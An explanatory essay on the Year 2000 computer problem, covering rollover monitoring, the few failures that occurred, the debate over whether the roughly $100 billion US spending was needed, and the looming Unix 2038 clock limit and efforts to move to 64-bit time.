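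According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the centre rated each industry and public service green, or normal, by default and asked contributors to report only incidents that might change the rating. A significant incident would turn it yellow, for caution, or red, for serious disruption. This saved the staff from reading thousands of messages reporting that nothing had happened. But an industry with no faults had the same green rating as one whose managers had missed faults or kept quiet about them.

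State and local reports went through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had about 800 employees working on the rollover. For the first time in anticipation of a single hazard, emergency managers in all 50 states and the US territories were on duty at once and in direct contact with FEMA.

The federal government told states and cities to be ready to cope with Y2K failures alone, at least at first. After a hurricane, states that escaped damage can send crews to the states that were hit, but if Y2K had caused failures everywhere, no state would have had crews to spare.

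The Senate committee judged that the coordination centre had done its job, despite a late start and problems during an exercise in December. But the night was quiet, so it tested only whether reports could reach the centre, not how well officials would have handled dozens of red ratings. When Senator Bennett closed his committee in February 2000, he urged Clinton to keep the centre open to deal with hackers and other threats to computer systems, according to the Deseret News.

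The International Y2K Cooperation Center ran a similar worldwide system called Global Status Watch. National coordinators in 159 countries sent standard reports before and after midnight. According to Internet Scout's *Y2K Global Status Watch*, anyone could open a summary page that showed each country's status and when it had reported, with links to more detail. Having the reports in one place made it easier to check a rumour about a blackout abroad.

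By 3 January, 135 countries had reported that everything was green, according to *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (International Information Programs, 2000). The next day, the number of countries with reports reached 142. But *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2000) records that only 74 of them had sent or updated a report since people returned to work. The other 68 countries' reports covered only the holiday weekend, when many offices were closed.

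### What New Zealand could reveal

New Zealand was the first industrialised country to reach 2000. Midnight there was 6 a.m. on 31 December in New York and 3 a.m. in California. If a power-station controller had locked up in Auckland at midnight, a Californian company with the same model would have had 21 hours to bring in extra staff or switch to manual operation.

This warning was useful only if the two companies had similar equipment and had made similar repairs. Bob LaRue, who managed Y2K work at the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric, said in the Los Angeles Times' *World Turns to New Zealand for Timely Answers* that his industry chose to watch New Zealand, Australia, Israel, South Africa and Britain because their preparations resembled those in the United States. He thought events in Zimbabwe would have little relevance. Some suppliers, particularly Japanese ones, sent technicians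 to New Zealand to watch their own equipment and report any faults to head office.

At 2 a.m. local time, New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission said that all 12 sectors it was monitoring were free of Y2K interruptions, Computerworld reported. Officials in Washington then followed the date change west across Asia and Europe. Koskinen appeared every few hours to say that systems were working normally. One official described the monitors as "just a sea of green" in the Los Angeles Times' *Bug Watchers Scan Globe, Report All Systems Go*. The staff were surprised that no country had received even a yellow rating.

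A quiet night in New Zealand was good evidence that repaired power and telephone networks could keep working past midnight. It was weaker evidence about organisations that had done less work, and provided little information about workplaces that were closed. New Zealand's banks did not reopen until 5 January. Canterbury Health, which ran 11 hospitals, told Computerworld that it would not know how all its medical equipment had fared until the working week began. Koskinen also warned that some services might deteriorate gradually, as would happen if errors built up in billing or stock records.

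According to Scoop's *Survey shows smooth start to the new millennium*, none of the country's nearly 100 large firms due to open on 1 January had a Y2K problem that stopped normal work, and a survey of 275 large firms on 5 January gave consistent results.

Green ratings also did not mean that every system worked. Guam, the first US territory to reach 2000, reported that its basic services were operating. But it had not finished repairing its food-stamp system, so staff issued the stamps by hand.

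People monitoring the date change could mistake an ordinary fault for a Y2K failure. Soon after midnight, people in Japan had trouble using mobile phones and calling the Philippines. The prime minister said the usual rush of New Year greetings had caused the problems, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

Monitors also needed to watch some systems at times other than local midnight. Many military systems ran on Greenwich Mean Time, so their clocks reached 2000 at 7 p.m. Washington time, wherever the equipment was.

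### The spy satellite failure

*In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reports that a computer system failed at the date change at a ground station that handled data from American spy satellites. The satellites remained under control and kept sending data, but the station could not process it for several hours.

Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre explained why the system failed in the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on 4 January. The system was always in use, and the department had no spare on which to test it from end to end. Engineers therefore tested it in segments, and the complete system failed even though every segment had passed.

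On New Year's Eve, Pentagon officials repeatedly told reporters that the military had no Y2K problems. Hamre said they had been telling the truth as they knew it. He did not hear about the failure until about 10.45 p.m., nearly four hours after it happened, and the backup was working an hour later. He privately mentioned a possible problem to several reporters that night, but said he would not have revealed a weakness in a spy system before he had a fix, especially during a worldwide terrorism alert.

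The news reached Hamre late, which explains the early assurances but not why the Pentagon let them stand until noon the next day, by which time the backup had been running for 12 hours. Hamre's security argument is reasonable for the hour or so before the backup started, but weaker for the following morning.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the United States had lost. The Chicago Tribune reported that the country's photographic satellites had been almost blind for nearly three days. According to the Deseret News, the Pentagon's spokesman denied this and said the backup gave half of normal capacity at first and about 90 per cent by the time engineers fixed the main system on Sunday night. Hamre called the recovery a "huge success story". But sources told Inside Defense that the agency in charge had never before tried to process data from more than one satellite by hand for a long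 period. The details were secret, so outsiders could not settle the question.

### Other failures and their causes

The Senate committee collected hundreds of unverified reports of other failures, mostly minor. These are the satellite failure and four others that affected money or health, including the PathLAN errors, which came to light later:

| What failed | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people | Y2K fault in electronic transfers through a bank | $50 million arrived a day late |
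| Card payments in some US shops | Merchants had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash software | Customers' accounts showed the same charge more than once |
| US spy satellite ground station | A fault that tests of separate segments had missed | Several hours without processed data, then reduced capacity for two days |
| Hong Kong Futures Exchange | Wrong calculations in the system that priced options | An outage; the committee lists no losses |
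| Down's syndrome screening in British hospitals | PathLAN miscalculated pregnant women's ages | More than 150 wrong results; staff told some high-risk women they needed no more tests |

PathLAN caused the most serious harm in the table. The rollover centres had little chance of catching it because hospital staff had no incident to report until months after the centres had ended round-the-clock monitoring.

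Several of the other failures happened even though a repair existed. CyberCash's upgrade, for example, was free. Shops that had not updated another payment program, ICVerify, could not settle their card transactions at the end of the day. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. A supplier could write one repair for thousands of customers, but each customer still had to install it.

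Other failures came from the repairs. In Milwaukee, the telephone company Ameritech updated its software for 2000 and introduced so many errors into the government listings in its phone directory that it agreed to reprint them. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K fixes put incorrect data on utility bills, and 20,000 customers received their corrected bills a month late.

The international network helped spread at least one medical warning. On 1 January, someone in Scotland noticed a fault in the automatic disinfection feature of a kidney dialysis machine, which could have spread infection between patients. The International Y2K Cooperation Center alerted its contacts the next day. By 4 January, Britain's representative thought the fault was probably unrelated to Y2K, but the warning was still useful because hospitals needed to know about the danger whatever its cause.

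### Failures missing from official reports

The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The 32 included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway. In Norway, for example, cash registers had failed in 7-Eleven shops and hospital X-ray machines had malfunctioned.

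Bennett blamed embarrassment for the unreported problems, telling the Senate that some foreign organisations had later denied problems that had really happened. But some countries may have thought a broken cash register too trivial to report to an international body. On the conference call of 4 January, Japan's coordinator said that every region had to report any glitch that might be related to Y2K. Bruce McConnell, the centre's director, replied that most other governments had probably asked only for serious ones.

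This difference makes it risky to compare countries by counting incidents. The Senate committee's list has 24 entries for Japan and three for Germany. Japan may well have had more failures, but its rules also guaranteed that officials heard about more of them.

Surveys found many more problems than official reports did. According to the Senate committee, surveys suggested that about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain had computer failures, and that more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems. Most of these firms had no reason to tell a national coordinator about a fault they could fix themselves.

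The official reports were much better at showing whether essential services were working, because a government could hide a faulty payroll program but could hardly hide a national blackout from its citizens. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says that national coordinators also predicted the outcome more accurately than outside critics, because they knew their own systems and expected the public to hold them responsible for mistakes. The Center was defending a network of coordinators it had built, but the absence of any major breakdown supports its claim. The coordinators' reports still cannot be used to estimate how many smaller systems failed.

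## Cost, and whether the spending was needed

After the quiet rollover, many people concluded that the repairs had been a waste of money. Nobody could say exactly how much they had cost, because organisations had no agreed way of counting Y2K spending.

### What the estimates include

The usual figure for US spending on Y2K is about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. It comes from *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study published six weeks before the rollover, and covers business and government spending from 1995 onwards. In the peak years of 1998 and 1999, the country spent about $30 billion a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of national output.

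Other estimates are higher, and they cover different groups:

| Who made the estimate | Whose spending it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| IDC, a research company | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
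| IDC | Whole world | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Whole world | $500 billion |

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gathered all of these estimates except the International Y2K Cooperation Center's. They cannot all be right, because the top of Gartner's range for the United States alone is higher than the Center's figure for all private organisations worldwide. Thomas gives a global range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says there is little good evidence for it.

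Companies' own estimates also changed considerably. The Senate Special Committee reported that by February 1999 AT&T had raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, and General Motors from at most $500 million to $890 million. In November, Brown and Campbell put General Motors' spending at no more than $600 million.

Much of the confusion about Y2K costs comes from systems that were replaced. Suppose a company planned to buy a $10 million accounting system in 2002 but bought it in 1998 because the old one could not handle the year 2000. It might report the whole $10 million as a Y2K cost, or report nothing because the money came from its ordinary computer budget. The real cost was that of paying four years early, which is about $2.1 million at 6 per cent interest, and less if the new system worked better than the old one.

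Brown and Campbell describe this as "shifting forward" investments that companies would have made eventually. The Senate committee says a large percentage of Y2K spending was already in computer budgets. Neither gives a figure, so nobody can subtract these purchases from the total. The $100 billion probably overstates the extra cost of Y2K, although any companies that did not count their own staff's time would have lowered the total.

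The official figure for Australia, A$12 billion, is also in doubt. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin suspects that it is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most Australian organisations and its whole programme cost only about A$544 million. Quiggin had mocked the Y2K scare in newspaper articles before the rollover, and he has made the fullest case that most of the money was wasted.

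### Three claims about necessity

People who call the spending necessary can mean at least three things: that unrepaired code would have failed, that the failures would have been catastrophic, or that organisations spent the money efficiently. Each claim could be true even if the next is false. A payroll program that printed 1900 on every payslip would have failed without causing a catastrophe. A company could have prevented a catastrophe and still wasted half its budget checking low-risk equipment such as fax machines.

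The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary, based on what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999, when analysts still expected 2–3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. That is a reasonable defence of the decision to act, but it does not establish that the money was well spent. A Slate retrospective ten years later noted that the committee had avoided any deep inquiry into that question.

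### The sceptics' case

Quiggin's main evidence is that countries and organisations that did little to prepare had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired little beyond their critical systems. The body's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Italy had no serious trouble when the date changed. According to Quiggin, small firms and schools that had made no repairs also had few or no problems when they reopened in January.

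Some engineers had expected this. Before the rollover, one who had worked on the bug in Britain argued that the average small business owner was behaving quite rationally by doing nothing about it.

Quiggin also gives reasons why date errors would rarely be disastrous. People were used to unreliable computers and had ways of working around them. Where a failure would be dangerous, engineers normally added an independent backup or made the equipment fail safely. The barriers at a level crossing, for example, drop when the power goes off. Many embedded systems lost the date whenever someone changed the battery. If such a device needed the right date to work, its owner would have found out long before 2000.

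Quiggin thinks events during 1999 should have settled the matter. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle dates in 2000 months early. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate of the number of such failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

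This estimate is less reliable than it sounds. If five critical systems had been going to fail in 2000, independently of one another, Gartner's proportions would still imply about a 7 per cent chance that none failed in 1999, so a clean record that year does not quite rule out a handful of serious failures. The early failures were also an unrepresentative sample. Brown and Campbell point out that these failures mostly affected forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can do without for a few days. They expected most faulty embedded chips to fail at the rollover itself.

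The sceptics were right that many forecasts were far too gloomy. In January 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a prediction that half of Japan's companies and 15 per cent of American ones would suffer a mission-critical failure. In 1998 the OECD thought significant short-term economic damage was likely, though it was unsure how much. The Australian Treasury was calmer, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. It was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence.

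### Why late starters might have escaped

Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters were better protected than they seemed. They used cheaper tools, other people's test results and clock rollbacks, and the Senate committee thinks that foreign observers underestimated how much repair took place in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had fixed their own plants abroad and influenced the countries around them. Countries that had run out of time for repairs switched to manual operation or put extra staff on standby. Even Japan, which had made extensive repairs, planned to have 100,000 computer staff on call on New Year's Eve.

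Defenders of the spending also doubt that so little went wrong, because news services reported far more failures than governments did. This weakens the sceptics' argument only for small failures, since neither Italy nor any other country could have hidden a collapse of its banks.

An article in The Conversation argues that software patches went out worldwide, so people who did nothing benefited from the work of those who prepared. This is true of anyone who installed the patches or bought a new computer in 1999, and of a shop whose bank had repaired its own systems. But it cannot explain why a firm that did nothing to its own old software had no trouble, because a patch doesn't fix software it was never installed on.

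Quiggin has two replies to the argument that late starters could borrow other people's work. If engineers had to check huge numbers of devices one by one, as governments said, then the results of someone else's checks should not have helped much. And if late starters could rely on the Americans, Australia should have relied on them too.

The first reply is only partly right. Owners could not learn from test results that a particular circuit board was safe, but they could learn that most relays never used the year, so they did not need to start with relays. The second reply is a good argument for a small country with simple systems, but it would not have worked for everyone, because somebody had to write the tools and find the faults. A bank with millions of lines of code also could not wait to see whether others would finish in time.

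Another common defence is that poorer countries depended less on computers. John Koskinen said in an interview, reproduced by The Co-Intelligence Institute, that some smaller organisations and governments relied less on complicated systems. Quiggin accepts that the argument could be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that the least advanced computer users should have had the oldest software and therefore the most faults.

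### How much the spending index can explain

The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to answer the critics by comparing what 50 countries spent. It took IDC's estimates of each country's spending in 1999 and divided them by the number of telephone lines, because it had no reliable count of computers. This "Y2K Spending Index" ranged from $2 per line in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, and was about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela.

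The centre thought the range was smaller than critics supposed and said that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more. But the index already adjusts, at least roughly, for the number of systems. If Sweden had differed from Bulgaria only in having more computers, its total spending would have been higher but its spending per line about the same. Dependence can explain the gap only if each system costs more to repair in a heavily computerised country.

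That is possible, because systems in such a country have more connections to check. The centre measured dependence by the number of telephones per 1,000 people. If spending per line should rise in proportion to this number, dependence could explain the whole difference between the United States and Venezuela, because the United States had about 5.6 times as many lines per person and spent 5.1 times as much per line. It could explain only part of the difference between the United States and Italy. The United States had about 1.4 times as many lines per person as Italy but spent twice as much per line. On the same assumption, Italy should have spent about $140 per line, but it spent $97.

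The assumption fails for Sweden and Bulgaria. Sweden's index was 159 times Bulgaria's, but the number of telephones per 1,000 people varied only by a factor of 36 across the 50 countries, from 19 in India to 679 in Sweden. Even if Bulgaria had had as few telephones per person as India, dependence would have left more than a fourfold difference in the index unexplained.

The centre also says that countries that started late paid less because tools had improved. This explains less than it seems to, because the index covers only 1999, when every country could buy the same tools. A late starter also had to do most of its spending that year, which should have raised its index relative to a country that had been spending since 1995. By IDC's figures, the United States spent $134 billion in total, or about $780 per line. If Italy's $2.5 billion for 1999 was nearly all it ever spent, the United States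 spent about eight times as much per line as Italy, rather than twice as much.

Some of the remaining gap probably has more ordinary causes. Programmers in Bulgaria earned a small fraction of Swedish salaries, so a dollar bought more repairs. The number of telephones was also a poor proxy for the number of computers in a country with many telephones and few computers. The centre says that some countries' costs were more visible than others'. A Bulgarian company whose own staff fixed a program during their normal hours might not have reported any spending.

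The index is therefore too crude to show that Bulgaria did almost nothing, and dependence on computers does not fully explain why spending varied so much. Quiggin writes that European countries had done "little or nothing", but Italy spent about $2.5 billion in one year. If the Italians concentrated on critical systems, as he says, their quiet New Year is evidence for making fewer repairs rather than none.

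The second difficulty is that Sweden led the index, and some analysts told the Senate committee that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Both points conflict with Quiggin's argument that only English-speaking countries responded on a large scale, partly because their managers feared lawsuits.

### Better evidence than comparing countries

Tests offer more direct evidence that unrepaired code would have failed. Thomas reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have left its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles unable to fire, in the equipment that activated them, and that the US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control. He also reports that his own consultants found an error on BP's oil platforms, and that BP said finding it was worth the cost of its entire Y2K programme. This last account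 comes from people who sold such programmes.

In *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) dismisses reports of this kind as anecdotes and says that the experience of unaffected countries is clear evidence against them. He is right that a list of alarming faults cannot show how common they were. Kraft's test of 832 controllers, which found only about three with a problem, is much more useful for that. But one well-documented fault, such as the one in a missile launcher in a British test, is enough to prove that some unrepaired systems would have failed, even though Italy had little trouble at the rollover.

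Failures before 2000 support the same conclusion. The President's Council cited surveys in which more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults. Thomas mentions an insurer that sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. These faults occurred in systems in use, so they can't have been caused by a tester changing a clock.

The same surveys are evidence against a catastrophe, because companies fixed the failures quickly and carried on, and the public noticed almost none of them. The council explained the lack of reports from small businesses by saying that they, too, tended not to mention problems they had fixed quickly. Quiggin takes this as an admission that most small businesses waited for failures and then fixed them.

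Brown and Campbell were more cautious about applying this experience to January. They thought individual errors tended to be minor, but that many at once could cause great confusion in an organisation that depended on computers. A company can assign its best programmer to one faulty program, but not to 50 that fail on the same morning.

Systems that people failed to repair are the closest thing to a direct comparison with repaired ones. Failures at shops that had not installed the CyberCash upgrade and at hospitals that used PathLAN show that unrepaired code could fail in 2000, and the PathLAN failure caused serious harm. Neither case suggests that society would have broken down without repairs.

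Evidence gathered before the rollover suggested that disaster was unlikely in electricity and telephone service. In September 1999 the GAO reported that experts thought basic telephone service was unlikely to be disrupted immediately even if companies repaired nothing, though billing and maintenance might suffer. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which strongly defended the repairs, acknowledged that a "failure" in power or telephone equipment often meant that managers would lack correct information but customers would still have service. It complained that too few people had asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

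The centre was much more worried about business software, and said that many financial systems would have stopped completely without repairs. This is more plausible, because such systems calculate with dates all day. Koskinen went further, and Quiggin quotes him as saying that if everyone had stopped work at the start of 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". No published test supports a claim that strong. Long interruptions to payments, wages and bills at large organisations seem more likely, and could have done serious economic damage even if nobody lost electricity.

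### When it was cheaper to wait

Quiggin's alternative to checking everything was "fix on failure", which means leaving a system alone and repairing it if it goes wrong. Checking a system in advance is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability that the system is faulty multiplied by the extra harm from letting it fail.

Suppose it costs $200 to check a fax machine that has a 2 per cent chance of a fault, and printing the wrong date would cause $500 of trouble. The check avoids an expected loss of only $10, so the owner should wait and fix the machine if it fails. A payroll system might cost $100,000 to check and have a 50 per cent chance of a fault that would cost $5 million. That check avoids an expected loss of $2.5 million, so it is worth doing in advance.

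Waiting for a device to fail was attractive because finding a fault usually cost more than fixing it, and a failure showed the owner where to look. Brown and Campbell say the largest costs were in searching for errors and testing the repairs. They cite a survey in which about 10 per cent of businesses were using this approach, known as "fix on failure", for equipment with embedded chips.

The method depends on someone noticing the failure, and the hospitals that used PathLAN did not notice for months. It also depends on having enough people to make the repairs. The railway Union Pacific had 7,000 COBOL programs and expected to need 200,000 hours to convert them, or about 29 hours each. If one program in ten had failed in the first week of January, the repairs would have taken 100 people about five weeks at that rate. If other companies had been in the same position, Union Pacific could not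 easily have hired more people.

Koskinen made a similar distinction. In the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he agreed that many people had made improvised repairs at the end and got through well, but said that large organisations with millions of lines of code could not have done so. Quiggin accepts "a vigorous remediation effort for mission-critical systems". They disagree mainly about how many systems warranted that effort, which is a narrower dispute than whether Y2K remediation was a triumph or a hoax.

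Organisations probably checked too much, because managers had lopsided incentives. As Quiggin points out, a manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the money saved and a lot of blame if something failed. A manager who checked everything could say afterwards that the checks had worked. Fear of lawsuits made managers even more cautious. These incentives may help explain why an Air Force group checked whether a Land Cruiser was ready for 2000.

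Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who served on several Y2K technical committees, told Slate that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was well spent. His estimate is a guess by someone who took part in the work. Even if he is right, Americans wasted $10 billion to $20 billion of the $100 billion. Some of the well-spent money paid for things other than preventing failures, such as many companies' first complete inventories of their systems.

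### Why a quiet night could not settle the argument

The lack of major failures on the night of 31 December 1999 is weak evidence about whether the repairs were needed, because a successful repair programme and a false alarm would both lead to a quiet night. Suppose someone beforehand thought the danger was equally likely to be real or a false alarm. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet night was, say, 90 per cent if the danger was real but the repairs were good, and 99 per cent if it was a false alarm. After a quiet night, the probability that the danger had been real would fall only from 50 per cent to 48 per cent.

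A quiet night at organisations that had repaired nothing would have been much more informative. If they had a 20 per cent chance of avoiding trouble when the danger was real and a 95 per cent chance when it was not, a quiet night would lower the probability that the danger was real from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. Quiggin was therefore right to look at the places that did least. But to use them as evidence, he needed to know that they had made no repairs and had no failures, and that their systems were similar to those of the organisations that did make repairs.

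Neither he nor his opponents had that information. The President's Council said it could not determine how many of the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States had had difficulties, because they had no regular way of reporting to the government. Those that did nothing probably also had the simplest systems. If so, their good luck is weak evidence about what would have happened at a bank that did nothing.

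Governments made little effort afterwards to find out whether the spending was needed. Quiggin found that Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The American council's final report was about 30 pages and mostly described the council's own activities. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question.

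A useful study would not have been difficult. In January 2000, a government could have asked a random sample of small firms what they had repaired and what had failed, and promised not to publish their names. It could have asked companies to divide their spending into searching, repairing, testing and replacement, and to say what year they would have replaced each system anyway. Engineers could have recorded what each fault would have done if nobody had found it, and someone who did not sell repairs could have checked their answers.

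The best evidence would have come from running the old software. An organisation that still had an unrepaired copy of its payroll program could have run it through January on a separate machine, using a copy of the real data, and compared the results with those of the repaired version. That would have shown how many errors the repairs had prevented and how much each would have cost. Congress could have judged the $100 billion in spending better from a sample of a few hundred programs at banks, hospitals and government offices than from the number of countries that reported few problems on the night of the rollover.

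## The Unix clock limit of 2038

Many computers never had the Y2K defect because they did not store years. Unix, an operating system from the early 1970s, counts the seconds since midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 1 January 1970. When 2000 began, the count went from 946,684,799 to 946,684,800, which caused no trouble. But Unix traditionally stored the count as a signed 32-bit integer, and in January 2038 the count will become too large for that format.

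### How the count runs out

A signed 32-bit integer uses the first of its 32 binary digits to show whether the number is negative, which leaves 31 for its size. The largest possible value is therefore 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. That many seconds make 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds, so the count will reach its limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038.

With four binary digits, the largest signed number is 0111, or 7. Adding 1 gives 1000, which the computer reads as −8. In the same way, one second after the count reaches 2,147,483,647, it becomes −2,147,483,648, and the clock shows 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901.

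A job that starts at 03:14:00 and ends ten seconds later will have a recorded end about 136 years before its start. Hackaday's *The Epochalypse* (2025) suggests that databases might reject new entries as too old and that scheduled tasks might stop or run at the wrong time.

Some systems will fail differently. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Bug de l'an 2038*, the Linux manual warns that a program with a 32-bit clock may get an error instead of a date. *Themis* (2026), a paper on testing file systems, describes an older format, ext2 with 128-byte file records, that stores every date after the 2038 limit as the limit itself. A file saved in 2039 and another saved in 2040 would then have the same date, and a backup program that looks for recent changes could miss the newer one.

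The designers of Unix had already rejected a much shorter limit. An early version counted sixtieths of a second and would have run out in less than two and a half years. Umbelino (2026), in *Forward to the Past*, quotes Dennis Ritchie, who helped create the C programming language, as saying, "Let's pick one thing that's not going to overflow for a while." The method they chose then spread through C programs to Linux, Android, routers and industrial controllers.

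### Failures before 2038

Software that handles future dates reaches the 2038 limit early, just as such software ran into the year 2000 problem before 2000. A 30-year mortgage that began after 19 January 2008 ends after the limit. *A look at the Year 2036/2038 problems and time proofness*, a personal blog post, says that this "supposedly" caused failures at some banks, but it doesn't name them.

Backup software is a better example. In *Do we have a plan for 2038?*, a discussion among users of the FreeBSD operating system, one participant points out that a backup program with the defect cannot keep a file for 15 years. This has been true since January 2023, because the file's expiry date now falls after the 2038 limit. Techniques de l'Ingénieur also reports documented faults in industrial products, some involving security certificates that expire after January 2038 and others involving data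 retention rules.

Microsoft Exchange mail servers failed in January 2022 when an update number outgrew 32 bits. TinyFish counts this as another early case of the 2038 problem, although the number was not a count of seconds.

### Moving to 64-bit time

The permanent repair is to store the count in 64 bits, which is enough for about 292 billion years. In one respect this is easier than a Y2K repair, because C programs refer to the time by a standard type, time_t, whose size the system's developers define in one place. If a program uses time_t consistently, recompiling it (translating its source code again) with the new definition may be enough. Y2K programmers often had to change each date comparison separately.

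Developers of the main operating systems have done much of this work. FreeBSD uses 64-bit time on every type of processor it supports except i386, the old 32-bit PC family. Linux developers replaced the 32-bit time interfaces in the kernel, the core of the system, piece by piece. Version 5.6 of the kernel, released in 2020, made it possible for 32-bit machines to run past the limit.

A new kernel does not fix the programs that run on it. Programs usually get the time through the C library, a collection of shared code, and exchange dates with many other libraries. The programs and libraries must all use the same binary interface, which includes the size and position of every field they pass to one another.

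Suppose a program expects a four-byte time followed by a four-byte file size, and someone updates only the library, which now writes an eight-byte time. On most modern processors, the program finds the correct time in the first four bytes and zeros in the next four, so it reads the file size as 0. This could happen with today's date, because the repair moved the file size.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had to prevent such mismatches across all its software. Phoronix's *Debian 64-bit time_t Transition Underway For Addressing Y2038 Problem On 32-bit Systems* counts more than 1,200 library packages whose interfaces might change. Giraud (2024) announced in February that the transition to 64-bit time was in progress, and Debian 13 came out with the change in 2025.

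The release notes, which Tokyo Debian (2025) quotes, make an exception for i386. Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie* explains that i386 now exists only to run old programs on 64-bit computers. Changing its time format would have broken many of those programs, so Debian left them with the 2038 limit. The release notes also tell users of 32-bit ARM processors, common in small devices, to rebuild any software from outside Debian and check it for silent data loss.

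### Where recompiling is not enough

A program recompiled to use 64-bit times still cannot store them in a four-byte field on disk. The older V4 format of the Linux file system XFS has this problem, so the XFS developers are retiring that format in favour of V5. Owners of databases that store times in four bytes face much the same job as date expansion in the 1990s.

Some owners could keep the four bytes and read them as an unsigned integer, which has no negative values. The count would then last until 7 February 2106, but it could no longer represent dates before 1970. As with windowing, every program that shares the data would have to adopt the new rule.

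Network formats are harder to change because the machines at both ends may have different owners. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks, sends an unsigned 32-bit count of seconds from 1900. That count will return to zero on 7 February 2036, almost two years before the Unix limit. A computer with a roughly correct date can work out which 136-year period the count belongs to. GPS receivers have to do something similar, because the original GPS week number repeats every 1,024 weeks. APNIC's *The last time* (2026), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, says it is unclear how all NTP software will handle the change.

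### What surveys of exposed devices have found

Umbelino works for the security company Bitsight and helped found the Epochalypse Project, a volunteer campaign for repairs. He looked for vulnerable machines that anyone could reach over the internet:

| Type of system | Number reachable | Evidence of the 2038 defect |
|---|---|---|
| NTP time servers | About 1.5 million sampled | 200,000 gave enough detail to assess; almost 60 per cent of those had 32-bit operating systems |
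| Debian web servers running Apache | About 900,000 | An estimated 76,000 were 32-bit, based on their age |
| Boa web servers, mostly in small devices | About 500,000 | Boa almost always runs on 32-bit systems |
| Fuel-tank gauges | 5,000 to 10,000 | Umbelino suspects most and has confirmed some |

The 60 per cent figure for time servers covers only the 200,000 that revealed their software, so it represents 120,000 servers, or 8 per cent of the whole sample. The true share could be much higher, but the other 1.3 million servers may differ, because old servers may be more likely to reveal their software. A server with a 32-bit operating system will not necessarily fail, since it may already use 64-bit time, as Debian 13 does on ARM. But the survey could not include the many devices without an internet connection.

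The history of the Boa web server shows how long a known defect can survive. In September 1999 its developers published a statement that Boa was ready for 2000 but warned about 2038. Boa has had no official maintenance since 2005, but manufacturers built it into routers, cameras and building controls, and half a million copies are still visible online.

The fuel gauges measure how much fuel a tank holds and help detect leaks. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published two vulnerabilities in these gauges that involve the 2038 limit. The vulnerabilities are already a risk, because an attacker who can change a device's clock can trigger the defect before 2038. Umbelino says that he and his colleagues have used false NTP and GPS signals in a laboratory to trigger the defect, crash systems and corrupt their logs.

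Owners of equipment that they cannot easily open may still be able to detect clock problems. *Securing Time Integrity in Energy IoT Against Clock Drift and Y2K38 Failures* (2026) proposes an algorithm that monitors timestamps from energy devices for clock drift and approaching overflows, without a trusted reference clock. An operator could use it to identify which device to replace, but it would not repair the device.

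### Was the Senate committee too optimistic?

In February 2000 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote that the 2038 problem was "not expected to cause pervasive problems". It reasoned that Y2K came from a widely used programming practice, while the 2038 problem came from a limitation of particular software, and that Y2K had made technical staff more alert.

The committee was partly right on both points. So many programs get the time from the same few libraries that a small number of developers could prepare a fix for millions of computers, and they began well before the deadline. But the affected software has spread much further than the committee's phrase "some UNIX operating systems" suggests, and many manufacturers put it in devices they never update.

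Umbelino expects a far larger problem than Y2K, comparing about 50 million internet-connected systems in 1999 with more than 30 billion today. The number of devices is a poor guide to the likely harm, because most of them may have no defect or may fail in ways that hardly matter. At the 2 per cent failure rate implied by early Y2K forecasts for embedded chips, 600 million of 30 billion devices would fail; at the final forecast of 0.001 per cent, 300,000 would. Nobody has measured the rate for 2038 well enough to choose between these figures.

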